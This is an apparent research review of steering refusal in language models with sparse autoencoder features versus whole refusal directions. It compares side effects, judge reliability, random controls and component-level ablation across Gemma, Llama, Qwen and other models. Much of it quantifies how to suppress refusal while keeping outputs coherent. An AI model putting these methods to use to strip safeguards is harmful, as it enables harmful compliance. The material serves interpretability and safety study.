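Testing every candidate feature is slow, so it would help to predict which ones are likely to have side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tests whether simple properties of a feature can predict this, using 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each feature's decoder direction at the last token of many Wikipedia passages, then recorded the changes in the model's logits (the raw scores it converts into next-token probabilities) and in autoencoder features at a later layer.

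Effect stability measures how consistently a feature's effect points the same way in different contexts. If Δℓᵢ is the change in the logits for passage i, and Δℓ̄ is the average change over N passages, then

stability = (1/N) Σ |cos(Δℓᵢ, Δℓ̄)|.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens and two passages. If the changes are (2,0) and (0,2), their average is (1,1). Each change has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the average, so the stability is 0.71. If the changes are (3,0) and (−1,0), the average is (1,0) and the cosines are 1 and −1. Because the formula uses absolute values, the stability is 1 even though the effects are opposite. Duan also used a signed version, which gives 0 here. The signed version is more relevant to refusal, since a feature that promotes refusal on some prompts and suppresses it on others would be of little use.

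Collateral spread measures how many other features move per unit of effect:

collateral spread = C / (E + ε).

C is the average number of later features, out of a fixed set, whose strength changes by more than 0.05. E is the average length of the change in the logits, and ε is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. If steering with one feature changes the strength of 12 later features and has an effect of size 4, its collateral spread is 3. With the same 12 changes but an effect of size 2, the spread is 6.

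A feature's geometry could plausibly predict these side effects. For a small push α along a direction d, the change in a later feature j is approximately αgⱼᵀd, where gⱼ is the direction to which that feature is most sensitive. A direction that overlaps with many of the gⱼ will move many features. Duan therefore measured crowding, a feature's average similarity to its nearest neighbors in the autoencoder. Other predictors included the lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors and its direct logit effect, meaning the effect its direction would have on the logits if it skipped the later layers.

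The table gives the strongest single predictors. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. "Features moved" is the raw count C.

| Model | Predictor | Outcome | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Crowding | Features moved | 0.47 |
| Pythia 70M | Direct logit effect | Features moved | 0.39 |
| Pythia 70M | Crowding | Stability | −0.36 |
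| Gemma 2 2B | Encoder length | Signed stability | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct logit effect | Features moved | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decoder length | Signed stability | 0.37 |

Combining predictors worked better. On features held out of the fitting, the correlation between the predicted and actual number of features moved ranged from 0.38 in Gemma to 0.63 in Llama. To test whether this is useful in practice, Duan ranked unseen features by their predictions and compared the top- and bottom-ranked ones on new passages. In GPT-2, the top-ranked features were more stable (0.61 against 0.54) and had less collateral spread (3.49 against 4.01). In Pythia, only the difference in stability was clear. In Llama (0.21 against 0.28) and Gemma (0.43 against 0.45), only the difference in collateral spread was clear. When Duan gave Llama an autoencoder with four times as many features, the benefit shifted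 from collateral spread to stability. A predictor that is useful for one autoencoder may therefore not work for another, even in the same model.

Even the features with the best predictions had a stability of only about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama, so the same push changed the logits in quite different ways in different passages. However, the passages had nothing to do with refusal. Collateral spread also counts every feature that moves, including any that help produce the intended effect, so a feature that causes refusal by activating many later refusal features would score badly.

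### Geometry and the strength needed to induce refusal

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, used geometry to predict something different, which is how much steering a feature needs before it affects refusal. They define steerability as the smallest coefficient that raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points:

α* = min{α : B(α) − B(0) ≥ 0.10},

where B(α) is the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts when they add α times the feature's direction. A low α* means that the feature is easy to steer with. They compared α* with neighbor density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its 50 nearest neighbors. This is nearly the same as Duan's crowding.

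In Gemma 2 9B, features in crowded regions tended to need a smaller push (rank correlation −0.546 across 73 features). Khan and colleagues attribute this to overlap. A push along one feature's direction is also partly a push along its neighbors' directions, and if those promote refusal too, the effects add up. Their data support this, since the neighbors of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with a common refusal direction as the neighbors of the other features.

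The relationship was weaker or absent elsewhere. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was between −0.29 and −0.51 at two layers but indistinguishable from zero at the deepest layer tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was about −0.2. In Qwen3 8B, there was no correlation among the 98 features that could raise refusal by 10 points. The features that never raised it that much tended to be in more crowded regions, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. Even where the correlation was strong, density predicted only how the features ranked by coefficient and explained almost none of the variation in its size.

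Khan and colleagues identified refusals with a phrase list, which caught only 57.5% of the refusals in a check of 160 replies. They argue that this error weakens the measured correlations, so the true ones are probably stronger. That isn't certain, because different features can produce refusals with different wording, as Joad and colleagues found for directions. The list may therefore have missed more refusals for some features than for others, making those features look harder to steer with than they are.

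They tested only increases in refusal and did not measure side effects. Their results may not apply to suppression, since Wollschläger and colleagues found that a direction trained only to induce refusal suppressed it poorly.

### How far geometric overlap predicts side effects

In GPT-2, Duan found that crowded features tended to move more of the later features. In Gemma, Khan and colleagues found that crowded features tended to need a smaller push to induce refusal. These findings are compatible, because in both cases a push along one direction also moves its neighbors. But they leave it unclear whether a crowded feature is the better choice. Suppose that raising refusal by 10 points takes a push of 2 on a crowded feature, which moves 10 other features per unit of push, or a push of 5 on an isolated feature, which moves 4 per unit. Either push would move 20 other features. Settling the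 question would require measuring each feature's side effects at the strength it needs to raise refusal by the same amount.

The results for Gemma 2 2B are harder to reconcile. Khan and colleagues found fairly strong correlations with crowding at some layers, while Duan found that geometry was only a weak predictor and that encoder length was the best one. The difference may come from the choice of features. Khan and colleagues selected features that were more active on safety prompts, and many of these features' neighbors probably had related functions. Duan sampled features much more broadly and measured effects on Wikipedia text.

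*Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which another kind of overlap, between a feature's direction and the average activation on benign inputs, did not predict selectivity at all. The study used LlavaGuard and Qwen3.5 9B, two models that take both images and text. It targeted implicit toxicity, which is harm that comes from combining an image and a text that may each look harmless. A small classifier used the autoencoder features to label each input as benign, explicitly toxic or implicitly toxic.

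A low overlap did not mean that a LlavaGuard feature was safe to remove. Zeroing a feature with an overlap of only 0.13 eliminated the implicit-toxicity signal, but it also lowered the average probability of the "benign" label on benign inputs from 0.78 to 0. Zeroing another feature, with an overlap of 0.83, eliminated the signal and raised that probability to 1. Zeroing random features changed nothing. In Qwen3.5, every candidate feature either failed to suppress the signal or disrupted the model's behavior on benign inputs.

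The second LlavaGuard feature's scores suggest that it is highly selective, but they would be the same if zeroing the feature made the classifier label every input benign. A test on explicitly toxic inputs could rule this out.

Dang and Ngo, by contrast, found the most degenerate output in the model whose refusal direction overlapped most with its average activation. The type of edit may explain the difference. Directional ablation also removes the part of the average activation that lies along the refusal direction. Zeroing a feature that is inactive on benign inputs doesn't change the activations on those inputs, even if the feature's direction closely matches their average.

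Park and colleagues also tested the effect on LlavaGuard's replies. Removing selected feature directions while the model wrote lowered the share of unsafe replies from 95.5% to 92.0% according to one judge, and from 91.0% to 83.5% according to another. This edit was weaker than zeroing the features, but the difference between these drops and the complete loss of the classifier's signal is still large. Duan's stability and collateral spread are also measured inside the model or at a single next token, so they may also predict poorly how much a full reply will change.

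## Sparse features against whole directions in a matched comparison

Researchers edit sparse features hoping to change refusal while disturbing the model less than editing a whole direction would. Testing this fairly is hard because a weak edit has little effect of any kind, so it can look more precise than a strong one. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared the two kinds of edit under increasingly strict conditions. In the model they studied most closely, the feature edits lost their advantage and did worse than the whole-direction edits once both were applied at the same layer.

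The paper treats an edit as localized if it produces more of the target behavior than the alternative for the same amount of internal change. This is a practical definition, and the paper doesn't claim that such an edit isolates the mechanism behind refusal.

### Two edits with one target

Luo and colleagues first computed a refusal direction from 150 harmful prompts that the model refused and just over 100 that it answered. This direction may differ a good deal from the usual one, which comes from comparing harmful and harmless prompts.

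One edit steers the model away from refusal along this direction. The other zeroes the features whose decoder directions are most similar to it, with the number zeroed ranging from 50 to 3,200 of the autoencoder's roughly 16,000. Since both edits start from the same direction, any difference in their results should come from the editing method, not the choice of target. The main tests used six sets of 160 harmful prompts, 960 in total, that the model normally refuses.

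The size of an edit is the length of the change relative to the length of the original activation:

size = ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖.

If an edit moves the activation (3,4), which has length 5, to (3,3), the change has length 1 and the size is 0.2.

Each control in the experiment guards against a particular mistake:

| Control | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Equal effect on behavior | A weak edit looks harmless because it achieves little |
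| Equal size of change | An edit looks effective because it changes more |
| Same layer | An edit looks inefficient because it is spread over many layers |
| Same subspace | A whole direction wins by using directions that the features can't reach |
| Coherence check | Garbled text counts as harmful compliance |
| Second judge | One judge's errors look like an effect |
| Random features | An effect of any large edit looks specific to refusal |

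### How the lead reversed in Gemma 2 9B

The unmatched comparison is weak evidence about which method is more precise, because the two methods raised compliance by different amounts. Steering at its default strength raised coherent harmful compliance from 0 to 0.31 and lowered MMLU from 0.680 to 0.628. Zeroing 800 features left MMLU higher, at 0.690, but raised compliance only to 0.15.

Luo and colleagues then compared the two methods at settings with roughly equal compliance rates, of about 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Compliance differed by at most 0.015, and the confidence intervals for the differences included zero. Matching the settings this way almost guarantees a tie in compliance, so the edit sizes and benchmark scores are more informative. At a rate of about 0.15, the feature edit had a size of about 0.20, compared with about 0.30 for steering, and the model scored slightly higher on MMLU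 and GSM8K with the feature edit than with steering. At about 0.20, the model scored lower with the feature edit, by 0.022 on MMLU and 0.047 on GSM8K.

Next they made the feature edit and the steering change equal in size. The table shows the rate of coherent harmful compliance under the feature edit minus the rate under steering, so a positive number means the feature edit produced more of it. The columns differ only in where and how the steering acted.

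| Size of change | Steering at all layers | Steering at the same layer | Same layer and subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.15 | +0.094 | −0.034 | −0.006 |
| About 0.20 | +0.104 | −0.058 | −0.037 |
| About 0.30 | +0.066 | −0.286 | −0.204 |

Sparse features performed better than steering at all layers, the usual baseline, at every model size. At the two smaller sizes, they also did not measurably reduce capability. From this comparison alone, one would conclude that sparse features give more efficient control.

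However, the feature edit acts at only one layer. When Luo and colleagues steered at that layer alone, steering did better at every size. At the largest size, steering reached a compliance rate of 0.496, compared with 0.209 for features, and the feature edit scored 0.122 lower on GSM8K. The second judge gave lower rates, 0.382 for steering and 0.145 for features.

The last column shows a test of whether steering won by using parts of the activation space that the chosen features don't cover. Luo and colleagues projected the refusal direction onto the subspace spanned by the features' decoder directions and steered along the result. For example, if the direction were (3,4) and the features covered only the first axis, the projection would be (3,0), which keeps 3/5 of the length. The real projections kept 0.68 of the length with 400 features and 0.84 with 1,600. Steering within this subspace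 tied with the feature edit at the smallest size and beat it at the other two.

### Why spreading the change made steering look weak

Steering at all layers divides the permitted change among the layers. Suppose a model has 40 layers, only one of them matters for refusal, and the size of an edit is the sum of the changes at each layer. With a total of 0.40, an edit made only at the important layer changes that layer by 0.40, which is 40 times the 0.01 it would get from an edit spread evenly.

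The actual imbalance was smaller. Steering at all layers used a coefficient of 0.05 to produce a total change of about 0.15, while steering at one layer used 0.16. For the largest change, the coefficients were 0.15 and 0.31. Changes at earlier layers also carry forward through the residual stream, so they can still contribute to the effect. But some of the total change probably falls at layers where this direction has little influence on refusal.

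Even at the same layer, zeroing features suppressed refusal less than steering did, and the reason may be geometric. Only the part of a change that lies along the refusal direction r̂ pushes directly against refusal. If the change has length L and makes an angle θ with r̂, that part has length L|cos θ|. Steering puts the whole change along r̂, so |cos θ| = 1. Zeroing features subtracts a sum of many decoder directions, each only partly aligned with r̂, so some of the change lies in other directions.

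The effect of zeroing features is also limited because it can only remove existing activity, while steering can keep changing the activations further. Compliance, as scored by the second judge, barely changed as the number of zeroed features rose from 400 to 800 to 1,600 (0.137, 0.149 and 0.145).

The reversal is good evidence that the features' first lead came largely from the choice of baseline. It is less clear that whole directions are always better, because the methods were nearly tied at the smallest size and Luo and colleagues ran the strict comparison at only one layer, which wasn't the one where features worked best. When they zeroed 800 features at five depths, compliance ranged from 0.075 to 0.290, with MMLU and GSM8K scores close to normal throughout.

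### Collapse when too many features go

Zeroing more features does not keep increasing the effect. Coherent harmful compliance was 0.22 with 1,600 features zeroed but only 0.09 with 3,200. It fell because only 31% of the responses were still coherent, not because the model had gone back to refusing. About 29% of the coherent responses were harmful (0.09/0.31), which is no lower than with 1,600 features zeroed.

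The coherence check is a simple program that flags responses with an abnormal length, too little variety in vocabulary, too few letters or too many repeated phrases. A response counts as coherent harmful compliance only if it passes this check and the judge labels it unsafe.

One person then read 101 of the outputs. These included 30 responses from the model with 3,200 features zeroed that the judge had labeled unsafe and the program had flagged as incoherent. All 30 were degenerate text, and without the program's coherence check they would have counted as successes. The check is less reliable for confirming harm. Of 30 responses that passed it after 1,600 features were ablated, the reader judged 25 to be real harmful compliance. The result for degenerate text is hard to dispute, although the audit was small and the reader knew which condition each output came from.

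The collapse barely showed in the MMLU score, which fell from 0.680 in the original model to 0.663 with 3,200 features zeroed, even though more than two-thirds of the replies to harmful prompts were incoherent.

The features far down the ranking had little to do with refusal, which may explain why removing them did more harm than good. Luo and colleagues measured how differently each feature behaved on refused and answered prompts, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. Negative values mean more activity on refused prompts. The average was −0.53 for the first 50 features but only −0.01 for those ranked 2,401 to 3,200. Zeroing the lower-ranked group removes very little information that distinguishes refusal, but it also removes information the model uses for other things.

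### One judge against another in Gemma 2 2B

A coherent response can still be harmless, so the result also depends on which classifier judges harm. Luo and colleagues used a small version of Llama Guard 3 as their main judge and the HarmBench classifier as their second. Llama Guard 3 labels whether a text is unsafe in itself, while the HarmBench classifier labels whether the response clearly does what the user asked.

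In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared the two judges with a human annotator, who had labeled 48 of 1,040 responses to GCG attacks as successful. Llama Guard 3 missed only 3 of the 48 but counted 20 responses that the annotator had rejected. The HarmBench classifier missed 21, many of them fake news or fake reviews, and counted 6 that the annotator had rejected. The labels come from one person, so some may be wrong. Still, because one judge tends to count too many successes and the other too few, agreement between them is stronger evidence than either verdict alone.

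Luo and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of responses on which the judges agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A value of zero means that they agree no more often than chance.

In Gemma 2 9B the judges agreed reasonably well, though less as the number of zeroed features grew (κ fell from 0.65 to 0.38). In Gemma 2 2B they parted completely on the feature edits:

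| Edit in Gemma 2 2B | Llama Guard 3 | HarmBench | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at all layers | 0.423 | 0.363 | 0.46 |
| 400 features zeroed | 0.302 | 0.121 | 0.26 |
| 800 features zeroed | 0.354 | 0.063 | 0.10 |
| 1,600 features zeroed | 0.477 | 0.008 | 0.01 |

As more features were zeroed, the first judge rated the model steadily more compliant, but the second rated it less and less able to do what the user had asked. These rates exclude responses that failed the coherence check, so the check had passed a lot of text that looked like ordinary writing but didn't answer the request.

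The HarmBench classifier's tendency to undercount can't explain this gap, because the classifier accepted 36% of the responses under steering. The prompts can't easily explain it either, because Llama 3.1 8B received prompts from the same collection, and the two judges' rates for its feature edits differed by only about 0.02.

The capability test results were consistent with the second judge's. The feature edits lowered GSM8K scores by 0.44 to 0.50 and MMLU scores by 0.12 to 0.19 compared with steering of equal size. The loss relative to the untouched model may be different, but it was clearly severe.

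Luo and colleagues advise against extrapolating from feature edits in small models to larger ones. This is sensible, but the number of edited features probably matters as well as model size. Yeo and colleagues suppressed refusal in the same model by editing only 20 features, and its GSM8K score fell by just 2 points.

### Random features and the loss of arithmetic

For a control, Luo and colleagues zeroed 1,600 random features in Gemma 2 9B. The model kept refusing, with coherent harmful compliance at only 0.015, and 99% of its responses were coherent. But it lost much of its ability to do arithmetic:

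| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | GSM8K | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2% | 70.0% | 0.7% |
| 800 refusal features zeroed | 68.7% | 71.3% | 0.5% |
| 1,600 refusal features zeroed | 65.7% | 65.7% | 0.9% |
| 1,600 random features zeroed | 68.1% | 38.3% | 1.4% |

The random edit appears less damaging on MMLU than zeroing the same number of refusal features, but it was far more damaging on GSM8K. Over-refusal and the coherence check didn't reveal the problem either, so an experimenter who relied on any one measure except GSM8K would have called the random edit nearly harmless. The result also shows that an edit made of sparse features can still be damaging.

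Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, offer a plausible explanation for the difference between the tests. They studied pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting some of its weights, and gave pruned models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Qwen3 8B lost 5% of the accuracy it could have lost on multiple choice, and 21% when it had to write the answer itself.

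When the pruned model could recognize an answer but no longer produce it, the first token of that answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. For example, when asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427", while the pruned model wrote "the 15th century", although it still picked the right date from a list. A multiple-choice test doesn't reveal this drop in rank because the model only has to prefer the right option to three wrong ones. In GSM8K, a single such drop can make the answer wrong.

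Pruning damages a model differently than zeroing features does, so this evidence supports the explanation only by analogy. The gap was also much larger in languages such as Swahili than in English, the language of GSM8K. But the random-feature result doesn't depend on the explanation.

This control is weaker evidence than it seems that refusal depends on the chosen features, because Luo and colleagues matched the number of features but not the size of the change. The change can be tiny when most of the random features are inactive. In Gemma 2 27B, zeroing 1,600 random features produced a change of 0.020, compared with 0.275 for the selected ones. It is unsurprising that such a small change did not affect refusal. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, by contrast, adding a random feature's direction nearly eliminated refusals.

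### Larger leads in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B

Compared with steering, features did much better in two other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they led by 0.303 to 0.377 when the changes were the same size. The only clear loss of capability was a drop of 0.062 on GSM8K at the largest size. In Gemma 2 27B, zeroing 1,600 features gave a coherent harmful compliance rate of 0.75, with 98% of responses coherent.

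In Gemma 2 9B, the same-layer comparison turned a lead of 0.066 into a deficit of 0.286. Luo and colleagues did not run that comparison on the other two models, which they steered at all layers. The leads in those models are larger, so they might remain in a same-layer comparison, but we can't tell from these results.

The steering baseline also looks suspiciously weak in Llama 3.1 8B. It never raised coherent harmful compliance above 0.057, even with a change of 0.77, more than twice the size of any feature edit. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the way Llama represents refusal. However, Wang and colleagues found that a single direction was enough to suppress refusal in the same model while keeping responses coherent. In the closely related Llama 3 8B, Wan and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, and all eight of their evaluators gave this a success rate at least 58 percentage points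 higher than that of the GCG attack. The prompts and the type of edit differed, but editing a whole direction can clearly suppress refusal in these models much more effectively than the baseline did.

The comparison in Gemma 2 27B wasn't matched, because the weakest steering that Luo and colleagues tried changed the activations by 0.60, more than twice as much as the feature edit. Slightly stronger steering reduced coherence to 16%. Even weaker steering might have worked better. They also ran this model in a compressed 4-bit form that solved only 12% of GSM8K problems before any edit, so they couldn't measure how much either method harmed reasoning.

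### No single feature acts as a switch

Zeroing one feature at a time had almost no effect on refusals in Gemma 2 9B. Zeroing the feature most closely associated with refusal raised coherent harmful compliance to at most 0.04, and the average effect across the top-ranked features was below 0.002. All the responses stayed coherent, so the edits failed because they were too weak, not because they broke the model.

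This is compatible with the finding that one direction can control refusal. A direction can be the sum of many features' contributions, so removing it removes a little from each feature. The group of features was also fairly stable. When Luo and colleagues ranked the features using three different sets of prompts, 671 appeared in the top 800 every time.

Changing too few features has no effect, and changing too many destroys the model's ability to write. In Gemma 2 9B, changing about 800 seems to have been a reasonable compromise, but the effect was modest.

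### Adding refusal instead of removing it

Luo and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse, trying to make Gemma 2 9B refuse harmful prompts that it normally answered. They either added the refusal direction or amplified the refusal features. At an edit size of 0.24, amplifying the features reduced harmful compliance to 0.17, while adding the direction reduced it only to 0.36. But amplifying the features also lowered the GSM8K score from 0.70 to 0.51, and to 0.04 at a size of 0.47. When they added the direction, the score stayed at about 0.68 throughout.

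The contrast is clearer when the two methods are matched on effect. Reducing harmful compliance to 0.30 with the direction took an internal change of about 0.30 and lowered the GSM8K score by 0.03. Doing so with sparse features took a change of only 0.24 but lowered the score by 0.19. Because the smaller change did more damage, the size of a change is a poor guide to its side effects, and matching on size alone doesn't make a comparison fair.

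Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, reached the opposite conclusion about features. They also wanted to strengthen refusal, here against jailbreaks, and compared feature steering with whole-direction steering at the same layer in four models. For each method, they chose the safest setting that kept losses on three usefulness tests below a fixed limit. Feature steering gave the better trade-off between safety and usefulness in all four models, including against types of jailbreak they had not used to build it. It usually needed tens to hundreds of features.

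Much of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the features. They compared activations for a harmful request on its own and inside a jailbreak prompt, looking only at the words the two prompts shared. They then kept only the features that shifted consistently across many such pairs. When they dropped both steps on Llama 3.1 8B, the method made the model safe but not very useful.

Their edit is also closer to whole-direction steering than its name suggests. It adds a fixed amount Δ to the selected features, which a mask m picks out, and leaves the autoencoder's remainder in place. Because the decoder is linear apart from a constant, which cancels, the result is

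x′ = x + αW_dec(m ⊙ Δ),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Everything after the plus sign is one fixed vector. So this is steering along a single direction, and the autoencoder's contribution is to find a better one. By contrast, zeroing a feature removes a different amount at each token.

The two results are therefore less contradictory than they appear. A direction built from well-chosen features can beat a plain difference in means, even if zeroing or amplifying a long list of features does not. The experiments also measured different side effects. Assogba and colleagues tested MMLU, instruction following and fluency, but not multi-step arithmetic, where Luo and colleagues found the worst damage.

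A good trade-off doesn't show that the features represent harm, either. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, examined the features that Assogba and colleagues had selected. They measured how widely each feature draws on the preceding text:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

where p(t) is the share of influence that comes from position t. If one position has all the influence, H is 0, and if eight positions share it equally, H is 3. Most of the effective features had low values and responded to position or other surface cues, not to harmful intent. They may work by detecting the wrapping that a jailbreak puts around a request.

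### Matched random controls for personal data

*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter random control to study a behavior other than refusal. The researchers trained three models on invented medical notes and tried to stop them from reproducing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. They tested one feature in each of 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data. Their edit subtracts twice the feature's contribution, which reverses it instead of just removing it.

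Each edit had a control that made a change of exactly the same length at the same tokens, but in a random direction. An effect counted as feature-specific only if the personal data became less probable and also fell in the ranking of possible tokens, and both drops were at least five times as large as the control's.

Of the 36 edits, 17 passed the usual test, a fall in the data's probability, but only one was feature-specific. That edit lowered the average log-probability of names in Llama 3.1 8B by 1.06, compared with 0.001 for the random directions. Relaxing the required ratio from five to two would have admitted only two more edits. In one Gemma 2 9B case, the selected feature lowered the log-probability of names by 2.8, but random directions lowered it by 7.5.

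The type of random direction also matters. Most random directions are unlike anything the model normally represents, so Lee and colleagues also compared the selected feature with the decoder directions of 20 other features from the same autoencoder. In another Llama case, the selected feature had outperformed ordinary random directions by a factor of more than two, but 14 of the 20 other features outperformed it. For the one feature-specific effect, none of the 20 came close to matching the selected feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that even partly random autoencoders can perform almost as well as trained ones on some measures, which makes this comparison a demanding test.

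The classification also matched the side effects in the three cases that Lee and colleagues checked. The feature-specific edit changed accuracy on three question-answering tests by at most one point, while two edits that had looked successful but failed the control lowered accuracy by 12 to 34 points. Three cases are few, and Lee and colleagues chose the features by the same probability measure they later used to evaluate them, which may have favored features that merely disrupt the model. But their control separates the size of a change from its direction, which zeroing an equal number of random features cannot do. Luo and colleagues did not run such a control for refusal.

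## Does changing fewer parts of the network reduce the damage?

One way to make an edit smaller is to zero sparse features. Another is to remove the whole refusal direction from the outputs of only some of the network's parts. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) used the second method on four chat models to find out which parts produce the direction and whether editing only those parts does less damage.

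### Which parts write the refusal direction

Attention and the MLP in each layer add their outputs to the residual stream, so an activation there is the token's starting vector plus all the attention and MLP outputs from earlier layers. Its projection onto the refusal direction is the sum of the projections of these vectors.

Suppose four upstream components (attention or MLP parts before the layer in question) add 4, 3, 1 and −1 units along the refusal direction, for a total of 7. Removing the direction from only the two largest outputs brings the total to 0. In a real model, later components would also respond to the change, so researchers can't predict the result from the sum and have to test it.

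Siu and colleagues began by removing the direction from every upstream output. They then repeatedly dropped the least important component from the edit, stopping when dropping another would have lowered harmful compliance by more than 5 percentage points. They used 463 harmful prompts to choose the components and 512 others to test them, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Model | Components edited | Effect retained | Harmful compliance when only the other components were edited |
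|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

"Effect retained" compares the harmful compliance rate after an edit with the rate after ablating the direction at a single point in the residual stream. Editing 28% to 48% of the upstream components retained 88% to 101% of the effect.

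The last column shows the effect of editing the complement, meaning all the components outside the selected set. If every component contributed equally to refusal, editing almost any large subset might suppress it. In Gemma and Phi-4 Mini, editing the complement did almost nothing, so the selected components matter more. In Mistral and Qwen it had some effect, which suggests that these models produce the refusal signal more redundantly, partly in components outside the selected set. Editing the selected components was still much more efficient, since they made up less than 30% of the components in both models.

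The largest individual contributions to the direction came from attention. Several attention components pushed towards refusal on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, while MLPs generally pushed towards it on both. The selected components accounted for only 50% to 63% of the direction, so suppressing refusal may not require removing the whole signal, although editing early outputs can also reduce what later components add.

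### Why half the coordinates are enough

Siu and colleagues reduced the edit further by using only some of the direction's coordinates, the individual numbers that make it up. They kept just enough of the largest coordinates to make up 95% of the direction's squared length, which is the sum of the squared coordinates. This took 51% to 54% of the coordinates in the four models. Applying this reduced edit to only the selected components retained 86% to 99% of the original effect.

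They conclude that refusal is partly aligned with the model's own coordinate axes. That would be notable, because in principle the individual numbers in an activation have no special status. But two calculations make the result less surprising. Coordinates that hold 95% of a direction's squared length also account for 95% of the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts along it, so the reduced edit removes nearly everything that the full one does. And if a direction's coordinates followed a bell curve, about 55% of them would hold 95% of its squared length, which is only slightly more than the refusal directions needed.

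The controls are also inconclusive. Using only the refusal direction's smallest coordinates produced at most 15% of the effect, but those coordinates made up only 5% to 10% of the direction's squared length. In another control, Siu and colleagues randomly rotated the direction but not the activations, and the edit stopped working. However, this rotation produces a random direction, and ablating a random direction usually does little even when all its coordinates are used.

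Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) give better evidence, in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, that some coordinates matter more than others. They selected coordinates by how strongly the model's output responded to each one, and could drop 85% to 96% of them while keeping most of the steering effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, one vector lost only about 5% of its success rate on a benchmark when they kept 9 of its 3,072 coordinates. But they could also drop about 40% of the coordinates at random with little loss, so the signal is spread redundantly over many others.

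### Side effects of the smaller edit

Siu and colleagues compared the side effects of two edits by measuring how far each moved scores from those of the unmodified model. The larger edit removed the direction from every upstream component, while the smaller one used only the selected components and about half the coordinates.

| Model | MMLU, larger edit | MMLU, smaller edit | GSM8K, larger edit | GSM8K, smaller edit |
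|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −3.0 |
| Phi-4 Mini | −22.4 | −2.0 | −28.1 | −1.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.7 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

In Phi-4 Mini, the larger edit raised perplexity on ordinary text from 9.6 to 12.2, while the smaller one raised it by 0.1. A difference in strength doesn't explain this, because editing the selected components, with all their coordinates, gave a harmful-compliance rate of 0.92, close to the 0.96 from editing every component. The 0.96 may be too high, since Llama Guard 3 can label degenerate text as harmful.

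With perplexity included, the smaller edit did no more damage than the larger one in ten of the twelve comparisons. The exceptions were the GSM8K scores in Gemma and Mistral. This count overstates how general the advantage is, because there was little damage to avoid outside Phi-4 Mini, where the larger edit never lowered a score by more than 1.6 points. Gemma's GSM8K score has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. The larger edit is also more disruptive than ablation at a single point, which leaves all the earlier layers unchanged. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a smaller edit can prevent severe damage, but that evidence comes from one model. The tests also measured only general ability, so either edit might have removed refusals made for reasons other than safety.

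### Why a sufficient set need not be the only one

A set of components is sufficient if editing it suppresses refusal, but a smaller or different set might also work. Suppose three components each add 4 units towards refusal, and the model refuses when the total is above 5. Editing any two leaves 4 units, so the model complies. Editing only the third leaves 8, so the model still refuses. Each of the three pairs is therefore sufficient and passes the complement test, even though the components are interchangeable.

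With four such components and a threshold of 9, editing either half of them would leave 8 units and suppress refusal, so editing the complement would work as well as editing the selected set. Qwen's result lies between these two cases.

Siu and colleagues say explicitly that they are claiming sufficiency, and their checks show that the sets of components aren't unique. At many steps of the search, leaving out any one of several components made practically no difference, so they repeated the search with these ties broken at random. For each model, 8 to 12 components appeared in every version of the set, and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some. Harmful compliance varied by less than 3 points across versions.

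The size of the set also depends on the stopping rules, ranging from 20% to 56% of the components across the settings they tried. They describe compliance as staying within about five points throughout, but they report compliance of 0.69 in Qwen under the loosest rule for the first round of elimination, compared with 0.89 under their standard settings.

### Tracing a steering signal through the network

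Researchers can locate an effect more precisely by following the connections between components. An edge carries one component's output to a later component, and a circuit is a set of edges that together produce some behavior. To test a circuit for steering, researchers steer the model but let the change pass only through the circuit's edges, holding all other edges at their unsteered values.

In three models, Cheng and colleagues found that 8% to 11% of the edges after the steering point carried at least 85% of the steering effect, while the remaining edges carried almost none. In two of the models, they also compared steering vectors from three methods. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90%, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. This may help explain why different refusal directions often have such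 similar effects.

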